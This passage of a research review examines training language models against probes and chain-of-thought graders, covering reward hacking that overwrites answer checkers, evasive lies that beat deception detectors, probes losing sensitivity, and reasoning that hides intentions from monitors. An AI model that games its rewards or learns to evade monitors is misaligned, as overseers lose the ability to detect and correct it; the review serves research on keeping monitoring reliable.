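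The researchers measure sycophancy by having a language model comment on a poem three times: once when the user gives no opinion, once after the user says they like it and once after the user says they dislike it. One model, Starling-LM, commented more positively than in the neutral case 70 per cent of the time when the user liked the poem and 7 per cent when the user disliked it. The measure is the gap between these figures, 63 points, which would be near zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion.

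Papadatos and Freedman had the language model write up to 32 replies to each request and kept the one with the highest reward, without retraining the model. Choosing from more replies widened the gap under the ordinary reward from a model called UltraRM, but narrowed it when the reward included the probe's penalty. The results were less dramatic with a second reward model, Starling-RM, because its ordinary reward already narrowed the gap and the penalty only narrowed it faster.

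This is good evidence that the probe's score is related to sycophancy, but it hardly tests whether a model would learn to evade the probe. Choosing the best of 32 replies can make any reply at most 32 times as likely. If one reply in 10,000 is sycophantic in a way the probe misses, such replies can make up at most 0.32 per cent of the final choices. GRPO has no such limit because each round of training builds on the changes made in earlier rounds.

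The probe may also have learned something simpler than sycophancy. In its examples about poems, the sycophantic comments were clearly positive or clearly negative, and the others were neutral. A probe that only detected strong opinions would separate these perfectly, and choosing bland comments would also narrow the gap.

### A probe against cheating at code

Other researchers have included a probe's output in the reward during reinforcement learning. They target reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. Reward hacking isn't exactly lying, but it raises the same question of whether a penalty for being caught removes the behaviour.

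In an experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, the language model Qwen3-4B had to solve programming problems. The test environment had a flaw that let the model's code replace the function that checks its answers. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09 per cent of its replies. After GRPO training with no countermeasure, it cheated successfully in 79 per cent. (The flaw isn't peculiar to this model. In a similar environment, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports cheating rates of 99.9 per cent for Phi-4-mini and 78.9 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B.)

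The researchers then subtracted a penalty, as large as the reward for a correct solution, whenever a monitor flagged a reply. One monitor was a probe fitted to examples of cheating on similar problems. It classified only 80 per cent of replies correctly during training, but cheating fell to 0 per cent. With a monitor that used the correct labels but flipped 10 per cent of them at random, cheating averaged 15 per cent. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe might be detecting something that comes before the cheating.

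However, the comparison rests on three runs per monitor. In each run, the model tended either to avoid cheating almost entirely or to adopt it, and the 15 per cent comes from the one run in three where it adopted cheating. The difference between no failures in three runs and one in three could easily be luck. A minority of runs, with various monitors, also showed signs of evasion. Where the model ended up cheating, monitors lost about 16 points of accuracy during training. The post also describes a run in which the model cheated despite the probe penalty, although its results section reports no such runs.

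### Ten runs instead of three

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated their work on a larger scale, with ten runs per setting and training that lasted twice as long. This time they trained the standard probe on other kinds of data, as a developer would have to without knowing in advance what cheating would look like. Most runs with a penalty from this probe ended in cheating, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

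Monitors with random errors did better, even when they were less accurate. Wong and colleagues work out why for a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time. A cheating reply earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, so on average it earns

$$0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average, even though it often fails. Because the errors are random, no style of cheating averages more than 0.8. A real probe, however, errs on particular kinds of reply, so a model that produces more of them can earn close to the full 3.5.

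This also explains the deceptive models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. If their detector had missed 43 per cent of lies at random, every lie would have had an expected reward of 0.29, and GRPO would not have reinforced lying over telling the truth, which had a reward of 1. The detector's average accuracy matters less than whether the model can learn during training where the detector fails. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work during training.

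They also tried dropping flagged replies from training instead of penalising them, along with a lower threshold and easier problems. In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The standard probe penalty had not reduced this agreement, but the new design cut it by 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the model earned more by inventing facts, the new design reduced inventions by only 9 points. The probe detected 68 per cent of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

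The most effective probe against cheating at code was fitted to examples of that exact behaviour, taken from three earlier runs without a monitor. With this probe, cheating stayed low both when the researchers repeated those three runs and when they trained on the problems in seven new orders. The probe in *Steering RL Training* may have done so well because it too was fitted to examples of the behaviour it was meant to stop.

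The two groups of runs differed in their activations. Wong and colleagues gave the same text to the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. The scores did not change in the repeated runs, but in the new runs the trained model's scores were 0.32 lower on average, about the same drop as with the probe that failed. Ordinary training can also shift activations, but the repeated runs involved just as much training and showed no such shift. A developer who looked only at the code would have judged both groups successful, even though the probe in the new runs was already becoming less sensitive to the behaviour it was supposed to detect.

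## Does it matter how the internal signal enters training?

After Wong and colleagues trained a model with a penalty from a probe, the probe sometimes gave lower scores to exactly the same text. This happened even though their training algorithm used the score only to make whole replies more or less likely, and never calculated how changing the activations would lower it. Other researchers let the algorithm differentiate the probe, so it can make that calculation, which gives training another way to lower the score.

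### Direct and indirect pressure

In the most direct route, a developer adds the probe's output to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\, p(h)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $p(h)$ is the probability the probe gives for the unwanted property, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For a linear probe with a logistic output, the gradient with respect to the activations is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h} = p(1-p)\, w$$

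where $w$ holds the probe's weights. Each update therefore pushes the activations against $w$, the only direction the probe reads.

Training can put pressure directly on the activations. For example, the "deceptive" probe described earlier, with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and $b = 0.2$, gave the activations (2, −1, 0.5) a probability of 0.67. Moving the activations to (1.49, −1.26, 1.53) lowers that to 0.12, but later layers could adapt to the shift and produce the same lie, word for word.

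In reinforcement learning, a developer usually subtracts the probe's score from the reward $R$ instead. The exact gradient of the average reward then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R\big]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes reply $y$. The first part makes replies with high rewards more likely. The second part is the direct pressure again, since it describes how the reward for a fixed reply changes when the weights, and so the activations, change. Policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO leave out the second part and treat the reward for each reply as a constant.

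With a given set of weights, the same text always produces the same activations. The reward can therefore favour one text over another, but it can't favour one way of computing a text over another way of computing the same text. This pressure on activations is only indirect, but it can still select the wrong texts. Suppose a model writes these three replies equally often, and $\lambda$ is 1:

| Reply | Task reward | Probe score | Total reward |
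|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the mistake | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Blunt lie | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Evasive lie | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The average is 0.43, so training strengthens only the evasive lie. No gradient reached the probe's weights or passed through the probe to the activations, but the model still learns to say things the probe misses.

The activations can drift as well, because an update that changes what the model writes also changes how it processes everything else. If some of that drift makes lies harder to detect, those lies receive more reward from then on. This may be why the scores fell in Wong and colleagues' runs.

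A developer can also use the probe before training starts, to decide which of two replies counts as better, as Cundy and Gleave did. That pressure is also indirect. Neither kind of pressure is safe in itself, since researchers who trained or attacked models specifically to defeat probes have sometimes succeeded.

### Ten probes for toxic replies

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both kinds of pressure on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without alignment training. The model responded to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier labeled each response as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 of these labeled responses.

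For the indirect version, the original model wrote five candidate replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Wehner and Fritz then ran DPO, using the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred one and the reply with the highest as the rejected one. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to choose the replies. Before training, 23 per cent of replies were toxic.

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
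|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The last column shows how well new probes, fitted to the trained model's activations, separate toxic replies from harmless ones. This separation worsened most when training used a classifier that had no access to activations, although one would expect training with probes to do the most damage.

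Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO teaches the model to tell preferred replies from rejected ones, which encourages it to keep the features that separate them. A more mundane explanation is that the same text classifier selected the training pairs in the first row and later labeled which replies were toxic. Training on those pairs should remove the clearest cases and leave replies near the classifier's threshold, which would be hard for any probe to sort. That would lower the AUC even if the model represented toxicity as clearly as before.

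The results are also noisy. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11 and 14 per cent is three replies. They say they can't tell whether the probe-trained model stopped producing toxic thoughts or only stopped writing them down. The second outcome would be more convenient for monitoring.

For the direct version, they fine-tuned the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments, using the loss $L + \lambda\, p(h)$ with a frozen probe. A developer might do this so that a model learns facts from an unfiltered website without becoming more toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 22 to 38 per cent. Adding the penalty brought it to 35 per cent, whether they used one probe or ten. An appendix reports 40 per cent without the penalty and 37 per cent with the same ten-probe setting, so repeating the experiment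 changed the rates by 2 percentage points, almost as much as the 3-point difference the penalty made.

The small effect is unsurprising given what the penalty measures. The probe reads the model's activations while it processes the toxic training comments. The words of those comments are fixed, so the model can lower the penalty only by making its activations look less toxic, not by writing something politer.

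Even so, the evasion was slight. The AUC of the probe used in training was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, while retrained probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that training mostly lowered all the scores together without changing their order. Suppose two toxic replies score 2 and 1, two harmless ones score −1 and −2, and training subtracts 3 from each. The AUC is still perfect, but a probe that flags scores above 0 now catches neither toxic reply. A developer who checks only the AUC would miss this, though lowering the threshold would fix it.

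### Probes that move with the model

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found a similar shift with more serious consequences. The study started with models that complied with harmful requests. When the probes stayed frozen, the models' activations crossed the probes' fixed boundaries, but their replies remained largely harmful. When the researchers kept retraining the probes, the models complied with substantially fewer harmful requests and became modestly less useful. A newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness at every layer.

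*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the same contrast and extends the method to honesty. The model writes its own replies during training, and the gradient passes through the probes into the model's weights. With a single probe, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max\big(0,\ 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the replies and $z(h_t)$ is the probe's score for one token, positive if the probe detects the unwanted property. A token stops contributing once its score is −1 or lower. The last term is a KL penalty that limits changes to the model's answers on ordinary prompts.

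With frozen harmfulness probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' average harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other version, the researchers refitted the probes after every change to the model, using the updated model's activations on a fixed set of labelled texts.

This probably works because it removes the easiest way to evade the probe. If training shifts all the activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, the labelled harmful texts shift too, so the updated probe moves its boundary and the loss rises again. The loss stays low only if the model's replies look more like the labelled harmless texts than the labelled harmful ones, and changing what the replies are about is one way to achieve that.

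The models still separated the two kinds of text after training. Probes fitted from scratch afterwards had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, against 0.88 and 0.89 for the starting models, and of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, against 0.99. Repeated retraining might have been expected to push the models towards losing this separation, which would have left the probes with nothing to detect.

The dishonesty probes were trained on examples in which a model had been instructed to deceive. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against these probes and tested whether it lied under pressure on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes per layer. The replies stayed coherent, and general performance was unchanged. The improved replies challenged false premises or mentioned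 facts that the original model had concealed.

These are some of the most encouraging results for training on internals, but two details weaken them. The researchers picked the version of the model with the highest MASK score among those that kept 95 per cent of their general performance, so 0.75 is probably somewhat too high. The AUCs above also come from texts like those used to fit the probes, so they show that the model still distinguishes honest from dishonest text of that kind, but not that a probe would catch the lies the trained model still tells.

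In the harmfulness results, explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of replies. One model answered a request about a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others produced vague text with no usable instructions, and a large share of the replies, especially from Mistral 7B, were broken text. The probe loss specifies where the activations should lie but not what a good reply would be.

### A frozen copy that reads the replies

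In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims a model presents as facts. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions that call for long factual answers.

The system uses one probe to find the factual claims in an answer and another to estimate whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model is shown that claim in a separate prompt and told to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. These scores are multiplied by the original model's ratings for legibility and relevance to give the reward for reinforcement learning.

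During training, these reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the trained model's text. As with Cundy and Gleave's detector, the trained model can evade them only by writing different text. This rules out both direct pressure and the drift that can make a probe on the trained model less sensitive.

The drawback is that the probe reads activations from a frozen copy instead of the model being trained. Those activations can represent how the copy processes a sentence, but not whatever led the trained model to write it. This matters little for factual errors, because the two models have roughly the same knowledge, but it matters more for deliberate lies, where the reason for using activations was that they might reveal something the text doesn't.

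Prasad and colleagues report 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, but most of that comes from what the system does while answering questions, and only part of it from a change in how the model normally writes. The full system samples 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim, picks the best with the help of the reward probes, and inserts it into the answer before the model continues. The 58 points divide as follows:

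| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without any help | 10 |
| Inserted corrections make the rest of the answer more careful | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged claims | 13 |

When the corrections were kept out of the answer, the reduction was 31 per cent. The original model achieved about the same reduction with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections, without any reinforcement learning. So training clearly helped, but the 10 per cent figure measures how much more truthful the model became by itself.

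The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the trained model didn't achieve its result by saying less. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers and also supplied the labels for the probes, so any consistent mistakes in its judgements would have affected both the training and the test.

The probes also still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among candidate corrections, the success rates were essentially the same with the trained model's activations as with the frozen copy's, though they checked this on a single seed. On the trained model, 85 to 88 per cent of the claims flagged by the monitoring probes were hallucinations, and these probes caught 56 to 61 per cent of all hallucinations. This was an easier test than the one for the reward probes, because training never rewarded or penalised the model for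 the monitoring probes' scores. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the wanted behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, and they accept that further optimisation might reverse this.

### Reading beliefs that reward cannot edit

Reward can't edit Goodfire's frozen copy, but that copy isn't the model that acts. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) proposes a design in which the system acts on the same beliefs that are being read, and reward still can't edit those beliefs directly.

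Byrnes thinks that straightforward use of interpretability tools in training language models is almost certainly a very bad idea, and bases an alternative on a theory of the human brain. People can feel compassion for a friend they can't see because they *believe* the friend is suffering. On Byrnes's account, something in the brain reads that belief and turns it into a reward. This doesn't usually make people lose the ability to represent suffering, because beliefs and desires are learned in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions fail, while desires, which assign a value to each thought or plan, change in response to reward.

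An AI system could have the same division. An interpretability tool would read the beliefs and help set the reward, which would update only the desires. Byrnes writes that "the loop doesn't close," meaning that no gradient from the reward would train the beliefs to look different to the tool.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction to the post. Suppose the system can already form two plans to deceive, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. Because of the separation, reward wouldn't directly create the second plan, but it would make that plan more common if the system tried it by chance. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm might also get slightly more reward than one that doesn't avoid it at all, and training could then improve it step by step.

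It is also unclear how to build this with a language model, which doesn't store beliefs and desires in separate places. A commenter on the post suggests gradient routing, which limits the weights a training signal can change, so that updates from the interpretability tool reach only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter adds that such weights may not exist, and that it isn't clear how to create them without making the model less capable.

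### Supplying the trait during training

Some methods change the model's activations during training, so that training pushes the model less towards the unwanted trait. These methods don't reward or penalise any reading of the model's internals.

One of these is preventative steering, which uses persona vectors. To make a persona vector for "evil", say, a researcher collects evil and non-evil answers, runs the model on both sets, and subtracts one average activation vector from the other:

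$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{anti-trait}}$$

Adding this vector to a model's activations usually makes it behave more as the trait describes. In preventative steering, the developer adds it during fine-tuning on data that contain the trait, so that a layer's activations become

$$\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

and removes it when training is over. It seems perverse to make a model more evil in order to keep it from becoming evil. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector relieves the model of the need to move in that direction to fit the data.

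*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the vector during training can push the model away from "evil", as well as relieve the pressure to move towards it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts the evil training data best when its activations have a value of 3 along the "evil" direction, and that it starts at 1. Ordinary training pushes the value up towards 3. If the vector adds 4, the total is 5, which is too high, so training pushes the model's own contribution down towards −1. Once the developer removes the vector, the model is further from "evil" than when it started.

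They measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. It went from 0.012 without steering to −0.021 with it. After training on intensely evil answers, the unsteered model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil, according to a language-model judge, and the steered one scored 33.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length, or with a sycophancy vector, barely helped. Steering also blocked some harmless learning. When all the evil training answers were in capital letters, the unsteered model wrote 99.4 per cent in capitals and the steered one 50.8 per cent.

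Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient directly, without a steering vector. When they forced its component along the "evil" direction to push against the trait, the model scored 0.5 after one round of training, compared with 90.0 normally. When they only deleted that component, the model scored 89.6 because it learned the trait through other directions.

That is awkward for concept ablation fine-tuning, the other main method of this kind. It subtracts a concept from the activations, as amnesic probing does, but during training. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions for the concept, the model computes with

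$$\tilde{h} = h - V V^\top h$$

and the gradient passes through the same projection. The model can't use those directions to fit the data, so training has no reason to strengthen them. But if the concept also has other directions, the model can still learn it there. (Grant and colleagues' deletion test left the activations themselves alone, so it is a warning about this method and not a test of it.)

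*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with concept ablation on nine tasks in which the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one task, a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, was supposed to pick up the French without becoming generally malicious. On average, preventative steering balanced the two traits better than concept ablation did. The paper's own method did better still at several points along the trade-off between the traits. It trains a small removable set of weights on the unwanted trait, attaches it during the main training, and discards it at the end. Results varied a lot between tasks, and the confidence intervals were wide.

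Grant and colleagues' results suggest that these methods can affect detectors even though none of them uses a detector to judge the model. The steered model's activations lay 7.0 units lower along the "evil" vector than the original model's, while the undefended model's lay 5.7 units higher. A developer who used that vector as a monitor would see a lower reading than before training, even though the model's answers still scored 33.3 for evil. Preventative steering moves the activations along the direction that the monitor measures, so it can make the reading misleading even when training doesn't reward the model for fooling the monitor.

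The steering can affect other behaviour too. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of hallucinations. With the strongest steering, the models still scored at least 70 per cent of the maximum for hallucination, but they became much less willing to help with harmful requests. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent for one model. Steering against sycophancy, however, raised that share from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent for another model. Each result comes from a single run. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any of the runs, so a developer who tested only for lost ability would have missed both changes.

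### When evasion is harder than learning

Neel Nanda, who helped develop concept ablation fine-tuning, suggests that whether such interventions hold depends on the model's alternatives, because gradient descent generally finds the easiest way to do well in training. If the only way to do well is to break the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by learning what the developer wanted, breaking the intervention only has to be harder than learning that.

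This argument explains some of the results above better than the distinction between direct and indirect pressure does. Wehner and Fritz's penalty on toxic comments left the model no acceptable way to lower its score, because the text was fixed. Prasad and colleagues' model could earn its reward by admitting a mistake, which is easy to learn. Training against the updated harmfulness and honesty probes applied direct pressure, which should be more dangerous, but it still changed the models' behaviour, probably because updating the probes made a simple shift in the activations useless. But the argument is easier to apply after an experiment than before it, because nobody has a general way to measure how hard evasion will be.

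The length of training also matters. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested a direct penalty against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In the main task, the model was trained to give incorrect financial advice. It was supposed to learn this without becoming malicious elsewhere, so it had an acceptable way to fit the data.

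They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They looked for features that made the original model misbehave when they strengthened them, and made the misaligned model behave better when they reversed the change. They kept 20 of these. During training, they penalised each one for moving beyond its value in a frozen copy of the original model. For the features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

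$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \max\big(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's value in the model being trained. For those that fall with misalignment, the difference is reversed.

After one pass through the data, the penalty at one strength reduced emergent misalignment by 93 per cent across six kinds of bad advice, while incoherent replies rose by less than 3 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, the penalty gave a better balance than preventative steering.

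The misalignment gradually came back with further passes through the same data, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first suspected that later layers had learned to work around the penalty, but misalignment returned even when they froze those layers. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's as the trained model generated text. The signal was therefore already present at that layer, in features outside the 20 they were penalising. They searched the layer again and found more features that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower during longer training.

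## What happened when written reasoning was graded during training?

Most of the probe experiments used small models, and Anthropic reports that it does not train its Claude models against monitors that read activations. The closest evidence for large commercial models concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both exposed it to graders during training, mostly by accident.

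### An intermediate step in plain language

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, treat written reasoning as another intermediate representation. Training shapes it to help produce answers that earn a high reward. A monitor, often a second language model, then uses it for a different purpose, such as predicting whether the answer is harmful. The ordinary reward doesn't require the text to contain what the monitor needs, just as a bird classifier's task loss doesn't require its "black wings" unit to represent wings.

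Written reasoning can be read without a probe, unlike activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Models also depend on written reasoning, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can take only so many reasoning steps before it has to write something down and read it back. But the reasoning it does within those layers need not appear in the text.

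Reinforcement learning also acts on written reasoning more directly than on activations. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $o$ the answer, the gradient for a whole reply has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z, o \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(o \mid x, z)$$

The algorithm applies the same reward to the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning is text, training can favour one chain of thought over another that leads to the same answer.

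### Grading only the answer

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that penalising a model for stating bad intentions reduced cheating at first, but the monitor no longer detected the cheating that remained. They proposed using only monitors that can read the model's output but not its reasoning.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that reasoning can become misleading even when only the output is graded. One mechanism is generalisation. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may also make its reasoning look safe.

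The other mechanism works through the first term of the gradient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's chains of thought mention a forbidden shortcut and half don't. A grader that sees only the answers approves 60 per cent of those that follow a mention and 90 per cent of the rest. The average is 75 per cent, so training reinforces the chains that don't mention the shortcut, at 15 points above average, and discourages those that do, at 15 points below. The model has improved if the approved answers really are safer, but if some of them take the shortcut in a way the grader misses, the model has learned to stop mentioning it.

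The paper introduces a mitigation for each mechanism. These mitigations improved the balance between monitorability and task performance compared with regular training, so developers don't have to accept the problem to get a capable model.

Other ordinary training choices, such as using a KL penalty, may also affect whether a model's reasoning matches what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway. The reasoning matched what the model did in the run without a KL penalty but not in the run with one. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance. A possible explanation is that the penalty also applies to the reasoning, so the model is penalized more for writing down a plan to cheat, which the reference model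 seldom does, than for leaving it out. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the same kind of penalty had helped to keep models honest.

Developers had some warning that reasoning was easy to spoil. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) said that monitorability may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a norm in its *Issue Brief* (2026): "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" The norm still allows training reasoning to produce better answers and actions, so it does not rule out either of the two mechanisms above. It also allows for exceptions such as process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps and might prove worth the loss of monitorability. The brief deliberately does not recommend that companies publish their models' reasoning, because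 publication would give companies a reason to sanitise it.

### Anthropic's exposures

The reasoning of Anthropic's models had already come under several kinds of pressure when the company released its Claude Mythos Preview risk report in April 2026.

| Models | What happened | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 | Pressure that probably discouraged revealing harmful information | Not published |
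| Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A separate error that let reward code read the reasoning | About 8% of episodes (Mythos Preview) |

In its pilot risk report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) attributed the first case partly to internal miscommunication, which became clear only when the evaluation organisation METR asked about it. The company said it had moved away from the practice with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

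Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mostly agreed, but objected that a model might be able to hide a misaligned goal without writing it out, especially after training pressure on its reasoning. A model may need many written steps to plan a long sabotage, but it may have a bad goal or notice a test without writing anything down. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low.

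The 8 per cent error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. Anthropic says it does not know whether this significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. Its report describes several tests that bear on the question:

- When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it solved them just as well. A code hidden in the exact wording would not have survived this.
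- The model does much better on hard mathematics when it can reason in writing, so a topic that never appears in the text probably doesn't get the benefit of long reasoning.
- On a test of completing a side task unnoticed despite long written reasoning, success rose from about 0 per cent for earlier models to 3.8 per cent.

The paraphrase test is a good check for the textual equivalent of the 0.99 and 0.97 scores, where text carries extra information in differences that no reader would notice. It can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase also leaves out whatever the original reasoning left out. The rise to 3.8 per cent could come from the error or just from the model being more capable. Anthropic would need a version of the model trained without the error to tell which, and its report describes no such comparison.

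Fixing the error also doesn't remove its effects from later models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic notes that this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic could have found the larger error in a few hours by inspecting what the graders received in 100 random samples. If 8 per cent of samples are affected, the chance that all 100 are clean is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. At 0.01 per cent, the same audit would miss the problem 99 times in 100. For errors this rare, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes the reasoning, keeps the rest of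 the transcript the same, and checks whether the reward changes.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, but he does not think the accidents are the main reason. Claude models sometimes reason in the part of the reply that users see, which graders are supposed to judge. The effects of grading that text could then carry over to the private reasoning, much as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes.

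### One and a half per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking

The same Redwood post praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect graded reasoning and found cases in its own past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders with access to the reasoning had scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

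OpenAI concluded that the effect was unlikely to have been substantial. Letting graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards they gave, and a general monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it graded reasoning on purpose, and various amounts of this training did not change the properties it examined. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had.

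Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident had caused. The remaining concern is about rare events. If the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the reward only there, the average reward would hardly change. The model could learn to leave out such remarks and keep reasoning openly about everything else, so the monitorability score would hardly change either. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the training made the models suppress something of this kind.

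OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to rule this out. Two graders that can't see the reasoning may disagree in, say, 3 per cent of cases just because their prompts differ slightly. An effect on 1 per cent of cases would be indistinguishable from that variation.

The amount of training behind such an effect is harder to estimate. The reviewer multiplies 1.5 per cent by 0.1 per cent and gets 1.5 in 10,000, but the product is 1.5 in 100,000. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's rough guess, the correct share is 150 million tokens, not 1.5 billion. The larger figure is right for another of the reviewer's scenarios, in which seeing the reasoning changes 1 per cent of the affected scores. The reviewer argues that 1.5 billion tokens could still exceed the reinforcement learning in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. With 150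 million, the argument is weaker, though not obviously wrong.

The average size of a grader's bias is a poor guide to how strongly training acts on it, because even a small penalty can have a large effect. Suppose eight replies to the same question earn equal rewards, except that one loses a little for a remark in its reasoning. GRPO divides each reply's difference from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation, so this reply gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the grader took off half a point or a hundredth of a point. In real groups the rewards usually differ for other reasons too, which dilutes the effect, and OpenAI's algorithm may work differently.

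According to the review, even in the bad scenario the reasoning would probably reveal most attempts at a harmful action about as well as before, but it would no longer give an early sign that the model had a bad goal.

### Less monitorable without any grader

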